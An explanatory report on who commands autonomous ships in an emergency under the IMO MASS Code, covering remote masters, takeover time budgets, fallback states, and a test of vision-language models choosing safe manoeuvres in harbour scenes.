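The group did not list the tasks. Another working group discussed delegation in the autumn of 2025, and in May 2026 the Maritime Safety Committee agreed that it did not need separate provisions "at this stage", according to IMO. Some delegations wanted the experience-building phase to include a careful assessment of the roles of the master and the ROC, so IMO may revisit the question.

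For now, companies have to find their own answers. Under the Code, for instance, navigation software should not be able to use or change a voyage plan without the master's approval. Suppose a fire at three in the morning forces a ship to head for a different port while its remote master is asleep at home. The Code does not say whether the officer on watch at the ROC can approve the new plan. One company might allow it and another forbid it, and if both use the same ROC, its operators will have to remember which rule applies to which ship.

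### Who prevails

The master's authority is wide but not unlimited. The table shows who should prevail in the conflicts most likely to arise in an emergency. Whether an outsider should prevail depends more on older treaties and national law than on the MASS Code.

| Conflict | Who prevails | Main authority |
|---|---|---|
| Master and software | Master | MASS Code 8.7.3 and 16.5 |
| Onboard master and remote operator | Onboard master | MASS Code 14.2.1.10; SOLAS V/34-1 |
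| Remote master and repair team | Master for the ship, team for the machine it is working on | MASS Code 14.2.1.10 and 24.2.7 |
| Master and company | Master, on safety and pollution | SOLAS V/34-1; ISM Code 5.2 |
| Ship and coastal state | Coastal state, within its powers | UNCLOS, especially articles 21 and 221 |
| Master and port fire service | Usually the fire service, on fighting the fire | National law |
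| Master and salvor | Master or owner, if the refusal is reasonable | Salvage Convention 1989 |

### The master, the software and the remote operator

Every person responsible for operating the ship has authority over its software. IMO says that the master, onboard crew and remote operators should all be able to intervene or override it, so an officer who sees the ship turning towards a rock does not have to call the master first.

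Friedman (2026) criticises this ranking in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, arguing that the demand for human oversight seems to contradict the definition of an autonomous ship and doubting that any function could be completely autonomous under the Code. But IMO defines an autonomous process as one designed to determine its actions without human intervention "under specified conditions". A process can meet this definition even if a person is able to intervene, just as a train can be driverless even if passengers can pull the emergency brake. The objection does apply to a ship that has lost its communication link and has nobody on board, since no one can then override its software.

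A conflict between people is harder to resolve. Suppose a remote operator is steering the bulk carrier along a coast when fire breaks out in the engine room. The master on board wants to turn so that the wind carries the smoke away from the crew, but the operator can see on radar that the turn would bring the ship close to a tanker. The master prevails, because the master is responsible for the ship and SOLAS bars anyone else from restricting a decision of this kind. The operator should report the tanker, and the master should take the warning seriously, but the operator may not hold the old course in the hope that the master will reconsider.

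The ranking is less clear if the master is not involved. IMO defines override as taking over functions under autonomous or remote operation, without mentioning consent. Where a bridge has navigation controls, a junior officer there should be able to take the steering from an experienced remote operator, whether or not the officer is entitled to. IMO says there should be clear lines of authority between crew and remote operators, but leaves each company to set them.

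The company also has to decide who takes command if smoke overcomes the master. On a conventional ship the chief mate does, as the officer next in rank. On a MASS the next in rank may be ashore, but the on-board rule requires a master on the ship. If the only other people aboard are two engineers, neither is likely to hold a master's certificate. The Code has no rule of succession for this case. Temporary command from the ROC seems the least bad option, as long as the link works, and the engineers need to know about it before they sail.

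### Technicians on a crewless ship

Suppose a crewless ship breaks down and a boat brings out a repair team. The IMO's definition of third parties covers the technicians as "other persons on board" for maintenance, so they are hard to exclude from the on-board rule. Read literally, the rule requires the master to travel with them. The company could instead send a second qualified master with the team, since command can change during a voyage.

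This is a sensible precaution for a week of repairs at anchor, but it seems excessive for a technician who comes aboard for 20 minutes to replace a radio. Some companies will probably ask their flag states for an exception. If they get one, the master will be ashore while people who work for someone else are on board.

The remote master is responsible for the ship, but IMO says that measures should prevent anyone ashore, or the software, from starting machinery that authorised people on board are operating or servicing. Technicians can therefore block the master from starting an engine while someone is working inside it, even if the ship is drifting towards a reef. IMO provides no exception for emergencies, which is probably right, because the master may not be able to see whether the person has got out. The master may also be unable to see whether everyone has left a space before releasing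 extinguishing gas into it.

The Code does not specify whether a remote master can order the team to stop work, or to stay and help. National laws often give masters authority over everyone on board, but a technician may reasonably question how far this applies when the master is ashore. A repair contract can settle most of this beforehand by requiring the team to follow the master's safety instructions. It should also let the team leave the ship on its own judgement, because the technicians will know before the master does if they cannot breathe, even though the master may have a better view of the weather and traffic.

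### The company

Formally, masters of autonomous ships have the same protection from their employers as other masters. The IMO tells companies to maintain the master's overriding authority in the safety management system for an autonomous ship, including any remote operations centre.

Distance used to help protect the master's authority, because a manager who disagreed had to argue by telephone with someone hundreds of miles away. At a ROC the manager can stand behind the master's chair, and the company controls the building, the screens and the passwords. SOLAS forbids the manager to stop the master from turning back to port, but a nervous master may decide against it just because the manager is there. A company that takes the rule seriously could keep commercial staff out of the control room during an emergency and record any instruction they give.

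The company may have good reason to cut the master off from the ship if intruders get into the ROC's network. It should have a separate mechanism to isolate the centre and shut down its control of the ship. The ship then enters a fallback state or comes under control from another location, which the ship's security plan should name. IMO does not say who may trigger the mechanism, or whether command moves along with control. If the master is in the compromised centre, someone else has to be ready to take over as master, because the original master would still be responsible for the ship but unable to reach it.

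Different companies may run the ROC and the ship. IMO allows a separate remote-operations company to have its own safety management system, which should supplement the ship's. The certificates should make clear how the two systems relate. The systems may still conflict in an emergency. For example, the ROC's procedures might require an operator to stop the ship when the master wants to keep moving. SOLAS protects the master against "any other person", so the master's decision should also prevail over the ROC's procedures.

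### Coastal states, fire services and salvors

A master's overriding authority does not displace the powers of the state whose waters the ship is in. Coastal states can make laws on safe navigation and pollution in their territorial sea under article 21 of UNCLOS. Under article 221, they may also take proportionate measures beyond that sea after a casualty that threatens serious pollution. The UK government, for example, can give directions to a ship's owner, master or salvor after an accident.

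A state may find it hard to enforce such a direction against a master in another country. An official cannot board the ship to speak to the person in charge, and if the ROC does not answer, there may be nobody else who can control the ship. IMO says that a ROC should have reliable communication with third parties, but gives a coastal state no direct means of controlling the ship. This is understandable, since an emergency channel for coastguards would also attract hijackers. A state can instead require a telephone number for the master, a way to prove that the caller is genuine, and a tug.

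Some states may prefer to keep autonomous ships out of their waters. According to IMO, one state reiterated its right to regulate their entry at the May 2026 session. In the resolution adopting the Code, IMO urges governments to facilitate the operation of ships that comply with it, but allows them to take further safety measures within their jurisdictions.

Foreign ships have a right of innocent passage, which lets them cross a territorial sea if they do not threaten the coastal state. Friedman argues that an autonomous ship's sensors might gather sensitive information unintentionally, and that the state might then treat its passage as no longer innocent. Article 19 makes this less likely, because the relevant clause covers acts "aimed at" collecting information to the prejudice of the state's defence or security. But a suspicious government could still use the argument to delay a damaged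 ship that needs shelter.

In port, a fire officer usually has legal powers to direct firefighting, but the master knows more about the ship, and the water pumped aboard can capsize it. This happened to the liner Normandie at its pier in New York in 1942, after firefighters had pumped thousands of tonnes of water into it. IMO says that a MASS should monitor its stability during firefighting, and that outside firefighters should be able to communicate with both the ship and the ROC. It does not say who may order the pumps to stop. The person who knows that a crewless ship is about to capsize may be in another country, so a port that expects such ships should agree with their operators on who may give that order.

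Salvors rescue ships and cargo in danger, usually for a reward. Under the Salvage Convention of 1989, the master can sign a salvage contract on the owner's behalf, and salvors have no right to payment for work that the owner or master reasonably prohibited. So a remote master can turn salvors away, but a court may later find the refusal unreasonable.

A crewless ship is not legally abandoned if its owner still intends to recover it, and the master ashore still has authority over it. But the crew of a passing tug may think it is abandoned, and IMO has no provision on what salvors may do when they arrive and cannot reach the ROC. The ship should at least broadcast that it has a master, with contact details, and display the same information in large letters on its side.

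### Survivors on a crewless ship

The on-board rule has limits when a ship rescues people at sea. Marine Link (2025) reported that in June 2025 the Maritime Safety Committee decided that crewless ships should be able to help people in distress and have a plan for doing so. Under the adopted Code, which follows this decision, rescue equipment should be safe to use without a crew, and the ship should be able to accommodate survivors until it can take them to a place of safety.

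Suppose a crewless ship picks up five people from a sinking fishing boat three days from land. Now that there are people on board, the master should be on board too, but nobody can get a master to the ship for days. The fishing boat's skipper is a seafarer but probably has neither the certificate to command the ship nor any knowledge of it, and may have hypothermia.

IMO does not seem to have intended this result, because it also says that survivors should have a way to communicate with a ROC. That provision makes most sense if the ship has no master on board. Excluding survivors from "persons on board" because they are third parties would also exclude pilots and technicians, and so most of the people whom the rule might protect.

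It is better to accept that the two provisions conflict and to put rescue first, because the duty to assist people in distress is binding under SOLAS, while the MASS Code is voluntary. The on-board rule's stated purpose is also to keep personnel and operations safe, and leaving five people in the water would not do that. The master should therefore stay in command from shore until the survivors land or a master can board. A flag state could write this exception into the ship's approval documents so that nobody has to work it out during a rescue.

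The survivors have no authority over the ship. They should have a telephone, an alarm and access to the lifeboat, but giving strangers a working helm would create other dangers. If a fire starts, they are the only people who can smell smoke or look through a door. The ROC should ask them what they see but should not rely on them to do anything about it.

### Who should have priority

The IMO has combined several approaches. The oldest is to give priority to the people on the scene, because they can go and look, can act when the link fails, and will suffer most from a bad decision. The Nautical Institute, a professional body for seafarers, comes closest to this position. Its *MASS* describes the master's location as a critical safety concern and calls for adequate crewing as a precaution, even at the experimental stage.

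The case for the ROC is that its staff may know more than the crew. Two people fighting a fire cannot also watch the traffic, calculate the ship's stability and telephone the manufacturer. A centre ashore can bring in specialists, and its staff are not exposed to the smoke. One view in the joint working group was that a master could continue in the role from a ROC, delegating tasks as necessary, given backup plans and a sufficient connection. The connection is a demanding condition, since the same emergency may cut the link or disable the sensors.

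A third approach is to allocate authority function by function. Ramidi, in *The MASS Code*, proposes that companies map responsibility for every critical function before any casualty. The map would show who may change the voyage plan, who can override the software, who declares a communications emergency and who authorises operation in a degraded mode. Ramidi adds that pilots, port authorities and emergency responders must also be able to understand the map. IMO already asks for part of this in the task allocation summary, a document that divides tasks between people and machines in normal, abnormal and emergency situations.

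A map of this kind would settle many of the questions the Code leaves open. Its weakness is that functions interact in an emergency. Shutting off ventilation to starve a fire may stop the generators, and with them the steering pumps, just when the person responsible for navigation needs to turn. If three people each have the final say on one of these functions, nobody can decide which matters most. Control can be divided, but one person still needs the authority to resolve conflicts, so the Code is broadly right to combine divided control with a single master.

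Finally, the software itself might be able to reject dangerous orders. This could help when an operator who has just been attending to another ship sends a command to the wrong one, or when an intruder deliberately sends a dangerous command. Many airliners work partly like this. In normal conditions, an Airbus prevents the pilot from pulling the nose up far enough to stall.

The software may wrongly refuse an order because it has misunderstood the situation. In two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, software that relied on a single faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down against the pilots' efforts, and 346 people died. A ship's master may also have good reasons to give an order that looks wrong. Running aground on sand is normally a disaster, but it can save a ship that would otherwise sink in deep water.

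IMO has no provision for software to refuse an order, and a permanent refusal would be hard to reconcile with the principle that people can override the software and take control immediately. A warning is easier to defend. The software could display a warning that the turn will bring the ship within 100 metres of a tanker and request confirmation from the operator. Once the master has confirmed, the software should carry out the order. Confirmation takes a few seconds, so the designer should reserve it for orders that are both unusual and hard to reverse.

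### Views of seafarers, companies and governments

Other seafarers' organisations have been more reserved than the Nautical Institute. *New International Framework to Regulate MASS*, a notice from the International Federation of Shipmasters' Associations (IFSMA), reports IMO's statement that the master retains overall responsibility even when ashore, but neither welcomes nor criticises the arrangement.

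Governments disagree mostly about emphasis. IMO's summary of the May 2026 debate records calls to keep the human element central, with clear roles and effective oversight in every mode of operation. It also records a warning against creating unintended barriers while technology and experience are still developing. The Cook Islands thought the draft gave the human element too little consideration, and asked what would happen to the many seafarers from developing countries who may lose their jobs.

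Another point in that debate was that many developing countries lack the technical expertise and institutions to oversee MASS. This matters in emergencies because a crewless ship may break down off the coast of a country that has never approved one and whose officials do not know whom to call.

Industry wants rules that do not change too often or arrive too late. One Sea, an association of companies that develop autonomous shipping, asked for an experience-building phase with standard data, strict timelines and an effort to identify barriers to using the technology. The on-board rule may be one of these barriers, because it makes a ship with a few technicians on board almost as expensive to command as a conventional one. Companies that want the rule relaxed will need evidence that remote masters have handled emergencies with people aboard, but the rule makes that evidence hard to collect.

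### National law

Because the MASS Code is voluntary, each flag state decides how far to apply it, and national definitions of the master still matter. The UK's Merchant Shipping Act 1995 defines the master as anyone, other than a pilot, who has "command or charge of a ship". The definition does not specify where that person must be, so the master could be ashore. But it could also cover two people at once, if a master on board has command while a remote operator has charge of the navigation, whereas the Code allows only one master. A company under the British flag would be wise to name the master in writing for every stage of the voyage.

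United States federal law on merchant seamen similarly defines the master as the individual who has command of a vessel. This definition also does not specify where the master must be. It does not by itself permit a crewless ship, because separate laws require minimum crews.

South Korea has instead passed a special law to promote the development and commercial use of autonomous ships. It told the joint working group about its national rules in 2024. The law took effect in January 2025 and allows exemptions from some ordinary shipping rules in designated waters. These exemptions are a practical way to gain experience, but an exemption from Korean crewing rules does not bind another state whose waters the ship enters.

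A ROC may also be in a different country from the flag state, which has jurisdiction over the ship but not over the office. According to IMO's records, one delegation told the joint group that a ROC, unlike a ship, cannot count as an extension of the flag state's territory. IMO's Legal Committee had already concluded that the two states would need arrangements to ensure effective oversight. These arrangements should cover emergencies. For example, police evacuating the building where a remote master is working need to know that a ship at sea depends on someone inside.

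### Liability and who had command

Some claims for damages do not depend on who was in command. Under the international convention on oil pollution from tankers, the registered owner is generally liable for a spill without proof of fault, so victims do not need to find out whether the master or operator made a mistake or the software failed. In the May 2026 debate, one state raised the possibility of strict liability for MASS with higher levels of autonomy as well.

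UNCLOS probably covers a spill that software causes without human intervention. Friedman sees a possible gap, because the convention defines pollution as something that people cause and so might not cover such a spill. But article 1 includes what people introduce into the sea "directly or indirectly", and if a ship controlled by a program spills its oil, the company that sent it out has surely introduced that oil at least indirectly.

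Command matters more after a collision, because liability usually depends on fault. A court would ask who was responsible for the decision and whether that person had enough time and information to make it. Ramidi warns that investigations could turn into disputes about system boundaries and contracts unless companies allocate authority beforehand. The remote master is particularly exposed to blame. A master who had ten seconds to override the software, based on a frozen video image, should not be blamed simply because the Code requires a named master.

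Good records would help to prevent this. IMO says that a ship's logs should be detailed enough to reconstruct its operation, including remote operations and automated decisions, and that companies should keep them for at least 30 days. These logs will show which console or program was steering, but not necessarily who was master, because command can change without any machine changing its behaviour. The company should therefore record the name of each new master and the exact time of the change.

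## Setting the time limit for a takeover and the fallback state

After settling who commands its ship, a company has to decide how long the software should wait for a person to take over and what the ship should do if nobody does. These decisions depend on each other because the wait has to end while the ship still has enough time and room to carry out its fallback.

### The basic condition

A human takeover prevents harm only if five steps fit into the time available. The ship's systems have to detect the problem and alert someone, and that person then has to get oriented, decide and act:

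time to detect + alert + orient + decide + act < time until harm is unavoidable

Harm becomes unavoidable before it happens, because a ship needs time to stop or turn. A ship travelling at full speed 100 metres from a rock will hit it whatever order is given. The right-hand side is therefore the time to the collision minus an allowance for stopping or turning away.

The ship's sensors and software use up some of this time before anyone ashore or on board knows about the problem. The remaining time is the time budget, and the person's takeover time must not exceed it.

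### A worked example

Suppose a small crewless cargo ship is sailing at 8 knots, or 4.1 metres per second, when an unlit barge at anchor comes within range of its cameras, 500 metres ahead. The ship will reach the barge in about 120 seconds. Suppose also that it takes two minutes to stop from that speed, slowing at a steady rate. (The two minutes are an assumption. A designer would take the figure from the ship's own trials.)

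The operator has time to respond even though the ship takes two minutes to stop and the barge is 120 seconds away at 8 knots. A ship that slows steadily to a stop covers half the distance it would have covered at its original speed, so this one needs about 250 metres. It has to start slowing when the barge is 60 seconds away at 8 knots, which leaves 60 seconds before then. If the ship's systems take 10 seconds to recognise the barge and raise the alert, the operator has about 50 seconds.

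In general, if *d* is the distance to the hazard, *v* the ship's speed, *a* the rate at which it slows down and *t* the time to detect and alert, then:

time budget = *d*/*v* − *v*/(2*a*) − *t*

The table gives the results for the same ship at three speeds, with *a* at 0.034 metres per second squared.

| Speed | Time to reach the barge | Allowance for stopping | Detection and alert | Time budget |
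|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 knots | 81 seconds | 90 seconds | 10 seconds | None |
| 8 knots | 121 seconds | 60 seconds | 10 seconds | 51 seconds |
| 4 knots | 243 seconds | 30 seconds | 10 seconds | 203 seconds |

Slowing from 8 knots to 4 roughly quadruples the time available for a takeover, because the ship takes longer to reach a hazard and needs less room to stop. At 12 knots, the ship cannot stop in time even if someone reacts instantly.

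Fifty seconds is probably enough for an operator already at the desk and watching this ship, since control-room studies suggest that such an operator needs 20 seconds or more. It is not enough for a master elsewhere on a crewed ship, who needs 2.9 minutes on average in an emergency. At 4 knots, the average master would be ready with about half a minute to spare, but one who needs 10 minutes would be far too late.

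The formula also gives the distance at which the sensors must detect the barge. At 8 knots, this is about 1 kilometre for the average master and 2.8 kilometres for one who needs 10 minutes. A good radar will show a steel barge at that range, but it may well miss a kayak.

Slowing down helps less than in the example if the hazard is moving. If two ships approach each other head-on at 8 knots and one halves its speed, the closing speed falls only from 16 knots to 12, and the time to collision rises by a third. Turning may also need much less room than stopping. International manoeuvring standards generally allow a ship 15 times its length to stop from near full speed, but only 4.5 lengths of forward travel while it turns through 90 degrees. However, a turn needs clear water to one side, and the operator has to know which side is clear.

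### Response time and response deadline

Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl (2021), in *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope*, give a condition for safe operation that a designer can apply to a whole voyage. The maximum response time is the longest the operator will need to reach the controls, understand the situation and be ready to act. The response deadline is the shortest time for which the automation can keep the ship safe by itself. Operation is safe if the response deadline is longer than the maximum response time.

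Both are worst-case figures, which makes the test suitably strict. As rough maximum response times, Rødseth and colleagues give 1 minute for someone who is awake but busy with another task, and 20 minutes for a crew who have to be woken and mustered. The deadline depends on the automation, and it determines where the operator may be:

| What the automation can do | Response deadline | Where the operator has to be |
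|---|---|---|
| Nothing without the operator | Zero | At the controls |
| Keep the ship safe for a while, without knowing how long | Above zero but unknown | Nearby, leaving only on their own judgement |
| Keep the ship safe and calculate for how long | Known | Anywhere from which they can return in time |
| Handle every expected event | Unlimited | Not needed at the controls |

The step from the second row to the third matters most for an unmanned bridge. An officer can safely leave the bridge for dinner only if the software can predict how much warning it can give. Software that handles nearly everything but cannot detect when it is about to fail does not meet this standard, however good its record.

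Each automated function on a ship has its own deadline for a human to take over. Rødseth and colleagues take the shortest as the deadline for the whole ship. If the navigation software can run unaided for another hour but a failing pump will stop the engine in six minutes, someone has to be ready to take over within six minutes.

They also describe what the software should do when it needs help: ask the operator to intervene and keep steering while it waits. If the operator doesn't respond by the deadline, the ship enters a fallback, such as stopping and holding its position. The deadline must therefore leave enough time for the fallback. In the barge example, the deadline falls about 50 seconds after the alert, while the ship can still stop before reaching the barge.

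The deadline for a takeover is a forecast, and it can change suddenly. Rødseth and colleagues acknowledge that a control system generally cannot know what a person at the helm of another ship will do in a complex situation. The software may calculate that eight minutes remain, and then a fishing boat turns and shortens that by six. A sudden failure is worse, because a crashed navigation computer can neither keep the ship safe nor give a deadline. A separate, simpler device has to detect that the computer has stopped sending signals and start the fallback.

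The maximum response time is also hard to establish, because there is no natural limit to how long a person can take. Somebody will eventually sleep through an alarm or faint. A company can choose a limit that its staff nearly always meet in drills and rely on the fallback for the remaining cases, but it should not describe that limit as a maximum.

Even so, the condition is useful because it makes a drawback of relying on people clear. Fjortoft and Rodseth (2020), in *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer*, argue that having a human available simplifies the automation, which can hand over whatever it cannot solve, and that this may make autonomous ships more likely than autonomous cars. However, the automation can be simpler only if the human has enough time to take over.

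### What "ample time" could mean

In paragraph 8.7.4 of the MASS Code, IMO does not specify how long "ample time" is. It refers readers to its principles for software, which also give no figure. Under these principles, people should be able to take over "in a time frame that minimizes risk and disruption to ongoing operations".

A single number would not work, because the barge example gives different answers at 4 knots and at 8 knots. Rødseth and colleagues' condition is a better test. Time is ample if, in every phase of the voyage, the response deadline exceeds the maximum response time by a margin that the company can justify to the flag state.

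Suppose the owner of the imaginary bulk carrier wants to leave the bridge empty at night in mid-ocean while the duty officer sleeps. If the officer has 20 minutes to take over, the software has to foresee trouble 20 minutes ahead, and at 18 knots the ship covers six nautical miles in that time. In good weather, the software could plausibly detect a large ship that early by radar, but not a drifting container. The owner would have to reduce speed, keep the officer awake and near the bridge, or show that the software can avoid such objects without help.

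When a failure leaves only seconds to respond, the ship should enter its fallback state before calling the person, so that they take over a ship that is already slowing down instead of one still heading for the rocks. Some of these fallbacks will turn out to have been unnecessary. An unnecessary slowdown in open water does little harm, but an unnecessary emergency stop in a narrow channel can be dangerous, so the rule needs to vary with the place.

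### From a degraded state to a contingency plan

Paragraphs 8.3 to 8.5 of the IMO Code set out three stages for responding to trouble: a degraded state, a fallback state and a contingency plan. Suppose a crewless coastal ship loses a radar, and fog then blinds its cameras, taking it outside its operational envelope. Its fallback is to slow down, leave the traffic lane and anchor. If the anchor drags and the ship drifts towards the shore, the fallback has failed, and the company activates a contingency plan.

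For the second stage, the designer should define beforehand what triggers each fallback, what the ship then does and how it recovers, and all of this should be testable. The ship's response should avoid harm to people, other ships, infrastructure and the marine environment, and the fallback itself should not create an intolerable risk. The ship should also be able to notify its crew and remote operators when it enters a fallback.

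IMO says that, depending on the risk assessment, a ship should have more than one independent fallback available at any time in normal operation. Fallbacks that use different manoeuvres may not be independent. Holding position and sailing to a sheltered bay, for example, both need propulsion and may both rely on the same satellite receiver, so a single failure could rule out both. In its chapter on risk assessment, IMO asks designers to consider foreseeable events that affect several systems at once.

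The form that accompanies the ship's certificate lists each fallback state, the conditions for entering it, and the ship's response. Where several fallback states are available, the form should also give any order in which the ship tries them, so that a remote operator can predict what the ship will do next.

IMO says much less about contingency plans. One sentence in the Code covers when they start, and the form has a table for them, but no provision sets out what they should contain. A fallback can reasonably be read as what the ship can do for itself, while a contingency plan can call on others. Since the ship may by then be unable to move or communicate, people ashore should be able to carry out the plan without its help. For the ship with the dragging anchor, they need to know which tug company to call, how long the tug will take and who is authorised to pay for it.

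The Code is not entirely consistent in its use of "fallback state". Its chapter on system design applies the term to any system that continues at a reduced level of performance, which sounds more like a degraded state. The difference matters because an operator who reads "fallback" on a screen has to know whether the ship is still within its limits. Companies would do well to keep to the meaning in chapter 8.

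### When the link fails

The connection to shore can fail even when the ship itself is working properly. IMO wants the connection to keep its full capacity after any single failure. If capacity does fall, the most important data should get through first, in the order set out in the Concept of Operations. Machinery should also tolerate the loss of the connection, because an engine that shut down in response would turn a communications fault into a much bigger problem.

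Under paragraph 17.2.9, the connection's performance should be constantly compared with stated requirements, and there should be measures for a weak or broken link, "including entering a fallback state when necessary". The words "when necessary" leave the company some choice. If the bulk carrier loses its link in mid-ocean, the duty officer can take the watch, and the ship need not enter a fallback state.

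Carrying on as normal is harder to justify for a crewless ship, because its master can no longer intervene. Even if its safest fallback is to keep sailing, the ship could hardly stay within its operational envelope for long.

The designer also has to decide how long the connection must be down before the ship treats it as lost. Satellite connections drop out for a few seconds fairly often, and a ship that anchored every time would be a hazard to others. But a ship that waits ten minutes at 8 knots travels about 2.5 kilometres with nobody able to stop it. IMO says that connection requirements should differ between phases of the voyage, and the wait should too. It might be several minutes in open ocean and a few seconds in a harbour entrance.

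A ship that has lost its link cannot use it to notify its operators that it is entering a fallback. A second channel that carries only position and status would help, and needs very little capacity. Without one, the operators have to rely on the fallback plan and the time since the link was lost. If they know that the ship slows down after two minutes and turns towards its anchorage after ten, they can estimate where it is and warn other traffic. This is a strong argument for choosing simple, fixed fallbacks over complex ones.

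A failed satellite network or a power cut at the ROC can also disconnect a whole fleet at once. The European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) lists four measures for controlling risk, one of which is the ability of a fleet of MASS to enter minimum risk conditions, its term for fallback states. A fallback that is safe for one ship may not be safe when a whole fleet uses it at the same time. Ten ships could block a strait if they all stop where they are, and if they all head for the same anchorage, they will meet there without operators.

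### Comparing the fallbacks

A fallback state is not necessarily safe. Rødseth and colleagues prefer the term "minimum risk condition" because a fully safe condition may not exist. A ship at sea with its engine stopped, for example, drifts, tends to turn side-on to the waves and depends on others to avoid it. EMSA similarly describes the condition as a "safe(r) state" in another study.

IMO does not rank the possible fallbacks. The table compares five on the basis of ordinary seamanship.

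| Fallback | What has to be working | Where it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Engine control, steering, some form of lookout | Strong wind or current, narrow channels |
| Hold position | Positioning, power, usually several thrusters | Traffic lanes, heavy seas, close to a fire |
| Anchor | Release gear, knowledge of depth and seabed | Deep water, above cables or pipelines, off an exposed shore |
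| Continue | Navigation software, sensors, steering, engine | Near coasts and traffic |
| Go to a refuge | The same equipment, for longer, and a route the master has approved | Narrow entrances, or with a dangerous cargo on fire |

Slowing down is usually the best first step because it allows more time for the takeover and keeps the other options open. However, the ship must keep enough speed to steer, because a rudder works only when water flows past it. A large ship may stop responding to its helm at three or four knots, or at a higher speed in a strong wind.

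A harbour ferry with a thruster at each corner can easily hold position. Most cargo ships have one propeller and one rudder and cannot do so if there is any wind. They drift after stopping, and a ship drifting at two knots will be six nautical miles away in three hours. A designer who writes "stop and await instructions" in the fallback form should therefore check what the ship will do after it stops.

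Anchoring keeps a ship in one place without its engine, and IMO says that a MASS should be able to anchor autonomously or remotely in a fallback or emergency. But the ship has to be almost stationary first, or it may lose the anchor and chain. The chain also has to be several times as long as the water is deep, and most merchant ships carry only a few hundred metres on each anchor, so they can't anchor over most of the ocean. Near the coast, the main risk is from cables and pipelines on the seabed, so the software needs a chart of them that it can read without a communications link.

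Continuing on course can be the right choice for a crewless ship that has lost only its communications link and is 500 miles from land. Stopping there would achieve nothing, while continuing may bring the ship back into coverage. The choice gets worse as the ship nears the coast, so it needs an end point. It is also the wrong choice whenever the ship's sensors or navigation software might have failed.

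A refuge is a sheltered place where the ship can wait or receive help. Navigation software is not legally allowed to change the voyage plan without the master's approval, and a ship that has lost its link cannot get that approval. The master therefore has to approve the refuges and the routes to them before departure, as part of the plan. The port or coastal state should also know about them, since it is unlikely to accept an unexpected ship with nobody aboard.

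The order in which a ship tries its fallback states can matter as much as which states are chosen. After losing its link, a crewless coastal ship might slow down and follow its approved route for five minutes in case the link returns, then leave the traffic lane, then anchor at a position that the master has approved. If a toxic cargo is burning upwind of a town, anchoring near the coast should be the last option. A blackout rules out several of these options.

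### A model that chooses the manoeuvre

A fixed list of fallback responses works well for failures its designers foresaw, but less well when the right response depends on the meaning of something outside the ship. Holding position beside a quay may be sensible, for example, unless the quay is on fire. Ordinary collision-avoidance software deals with the position and movement of objects, so it might pass a buoy flying a diver's flag as closely as any other buoy, although the flag means there may be people under the water.

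Kim Alexander Christensen and colleagues tested whether a vision-language model, an AI model that interprets images and answers in text, could supply the missing understanding. *Foundation models on the bridge* describes their system, Semantic Lookout, which moves a vessel somewhere safer after an alert and before a human takes over.

The model can only choose a numbered path or hold position. When an alert arrives, the system takes one picture from a forward-facing camera and identifies which parts show water. It draws short, straight paths ahead of the vessel and discards any that leave the water or come within 40 pixels of anything that isn't water. It keeps up to 15 paths, well spread out, and prints a number at the end of each, with zero reserved for holding position.

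The model receives the numbered picture and returns a short answer in a fixed format: a description of the scene, why it matters, the action to take, the chosen number and a confidence level. The vessel then follows the chosen path at one knot until the operator takes over by joystick. If the answer is late or malformed, or if no safe path exists, the vessel holds its position and notifies the ROC.

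Restricting the model in this way is sensible because it stops a model that misreads the scene from choosing a path straight into a visible quay, although the model can still choose a bad path. The checks are crude because forty pixels may represent several metres at a distance but much less close to the hull, where the margin matters most.

A separate monitor is meant to raise the alert. It turns each camera image into a one-sentence description, compares this with descriptions of 1,000 ordinary scenes, and treats the scene as an anomaly if its description is unlike all of them. In a small test, it caught all 10 artificial anomalies and wrongly flagged about 4% of 100 ordinary images. The monitor can check an image every second or two, so if the errors were independent, it would raise a false alarm at least once a minute on average. In practice the errors would probably come in clusters,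 but the rate still looks too high for an operator supervising several ships.

### How well the model chose

The researchers tested the system on 40 harbour scenes taken from milliAmpere1, a five-metre research vessel. Ten scenes contained a diver's flag, ten a person in the water, ten a fire and ten a sign such as a keep-out notice. The flags and people were real, but the researchers added the fires and signs with an AI image editor.

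The first test checked whether the models understood the scenes, using 21 combinations of model and settings. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 1 against a description written by a person. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting scored 0.87 but took 59 seconds, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 in under 6 seconds. The extra 53 seconds raised the score by only 0.04 and would have used up the whole time budget in the barge example.

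Scores differed widely between hazards, which the averages don't show. GPT-5 at the highest setting scored 0.96 on fires but only 0.62 on diver's flags, which are small and easy to mistake for ordinary buoys. A version of GPT-5 also did the scoring. It had no information about which company's model had written each answer, but it may still have given higher scores to answers that resembled its own.

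The researchers then compared the models' choices with human judgement. At least 11 people looked at each scene, marked every path they found acceptable and picked the best. A path counted as acceptable if at least 60% of them marked it. Each model answered three times, and the researchers used its majority answer. A tie counted as a choice to hold position.

| Method | Chose an acceptable path | Chose one of the best paths | Average time per answer |
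|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 68% | 48% | 16 seconds |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 60% | 40% | 7 seconds |
| GPT-4.1 | 45% | 38% | 6 seconds |
| Always hold position | 45% | 38% | None |
| Always take the path furthest to starboard | 50% | 13% | None |

The best model did better than the simple rules, but it still chose a path people did not accept in about a third of the scenes. Its advantage is also uncertain because there were only 40 scenes. The 95% confidence interval for its acceptance rate runs from 52% to 80%, compared with 31% to 60% for holding position.

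GPT-4.1 described the scenes almost as well as any model, but its choices scored exactly the same as a rule that ignores the picture. Recognising that a diver is nearby is evidently easier than picking the path that keeps clear of the diver. An operator who reads a correct explanation on the screen should therefore not assume that the manoeuvre is also correct.

### Distance from fires and the field run

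For the ten fire scenes, the researchers calculated how much each method would change the vessel's distance from the fire. They simulated movement at one knot and assumed the fire stayed in one place. After 60 seconds, the best model had increased the distance by 3.5 metres on average. Keeping course reduced it by 4.3 metres and keeping to starboard by 2.9 metres, while holding position left it unchanged.

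The model's choices took the vessel farther from the fire overall, but the gain was small. One scene accounted for 19.5 metres of it, and the other nine gained less than 2 metres on average. In the first 10 seconds, the model's choices brought the vessel slightly closer to the fire. The extra distance would not protect a vessel from smoke, which the simulation left out, or from an explosion. A faster ship could move away more quickly, but a wrong choice would also be more dangerous.

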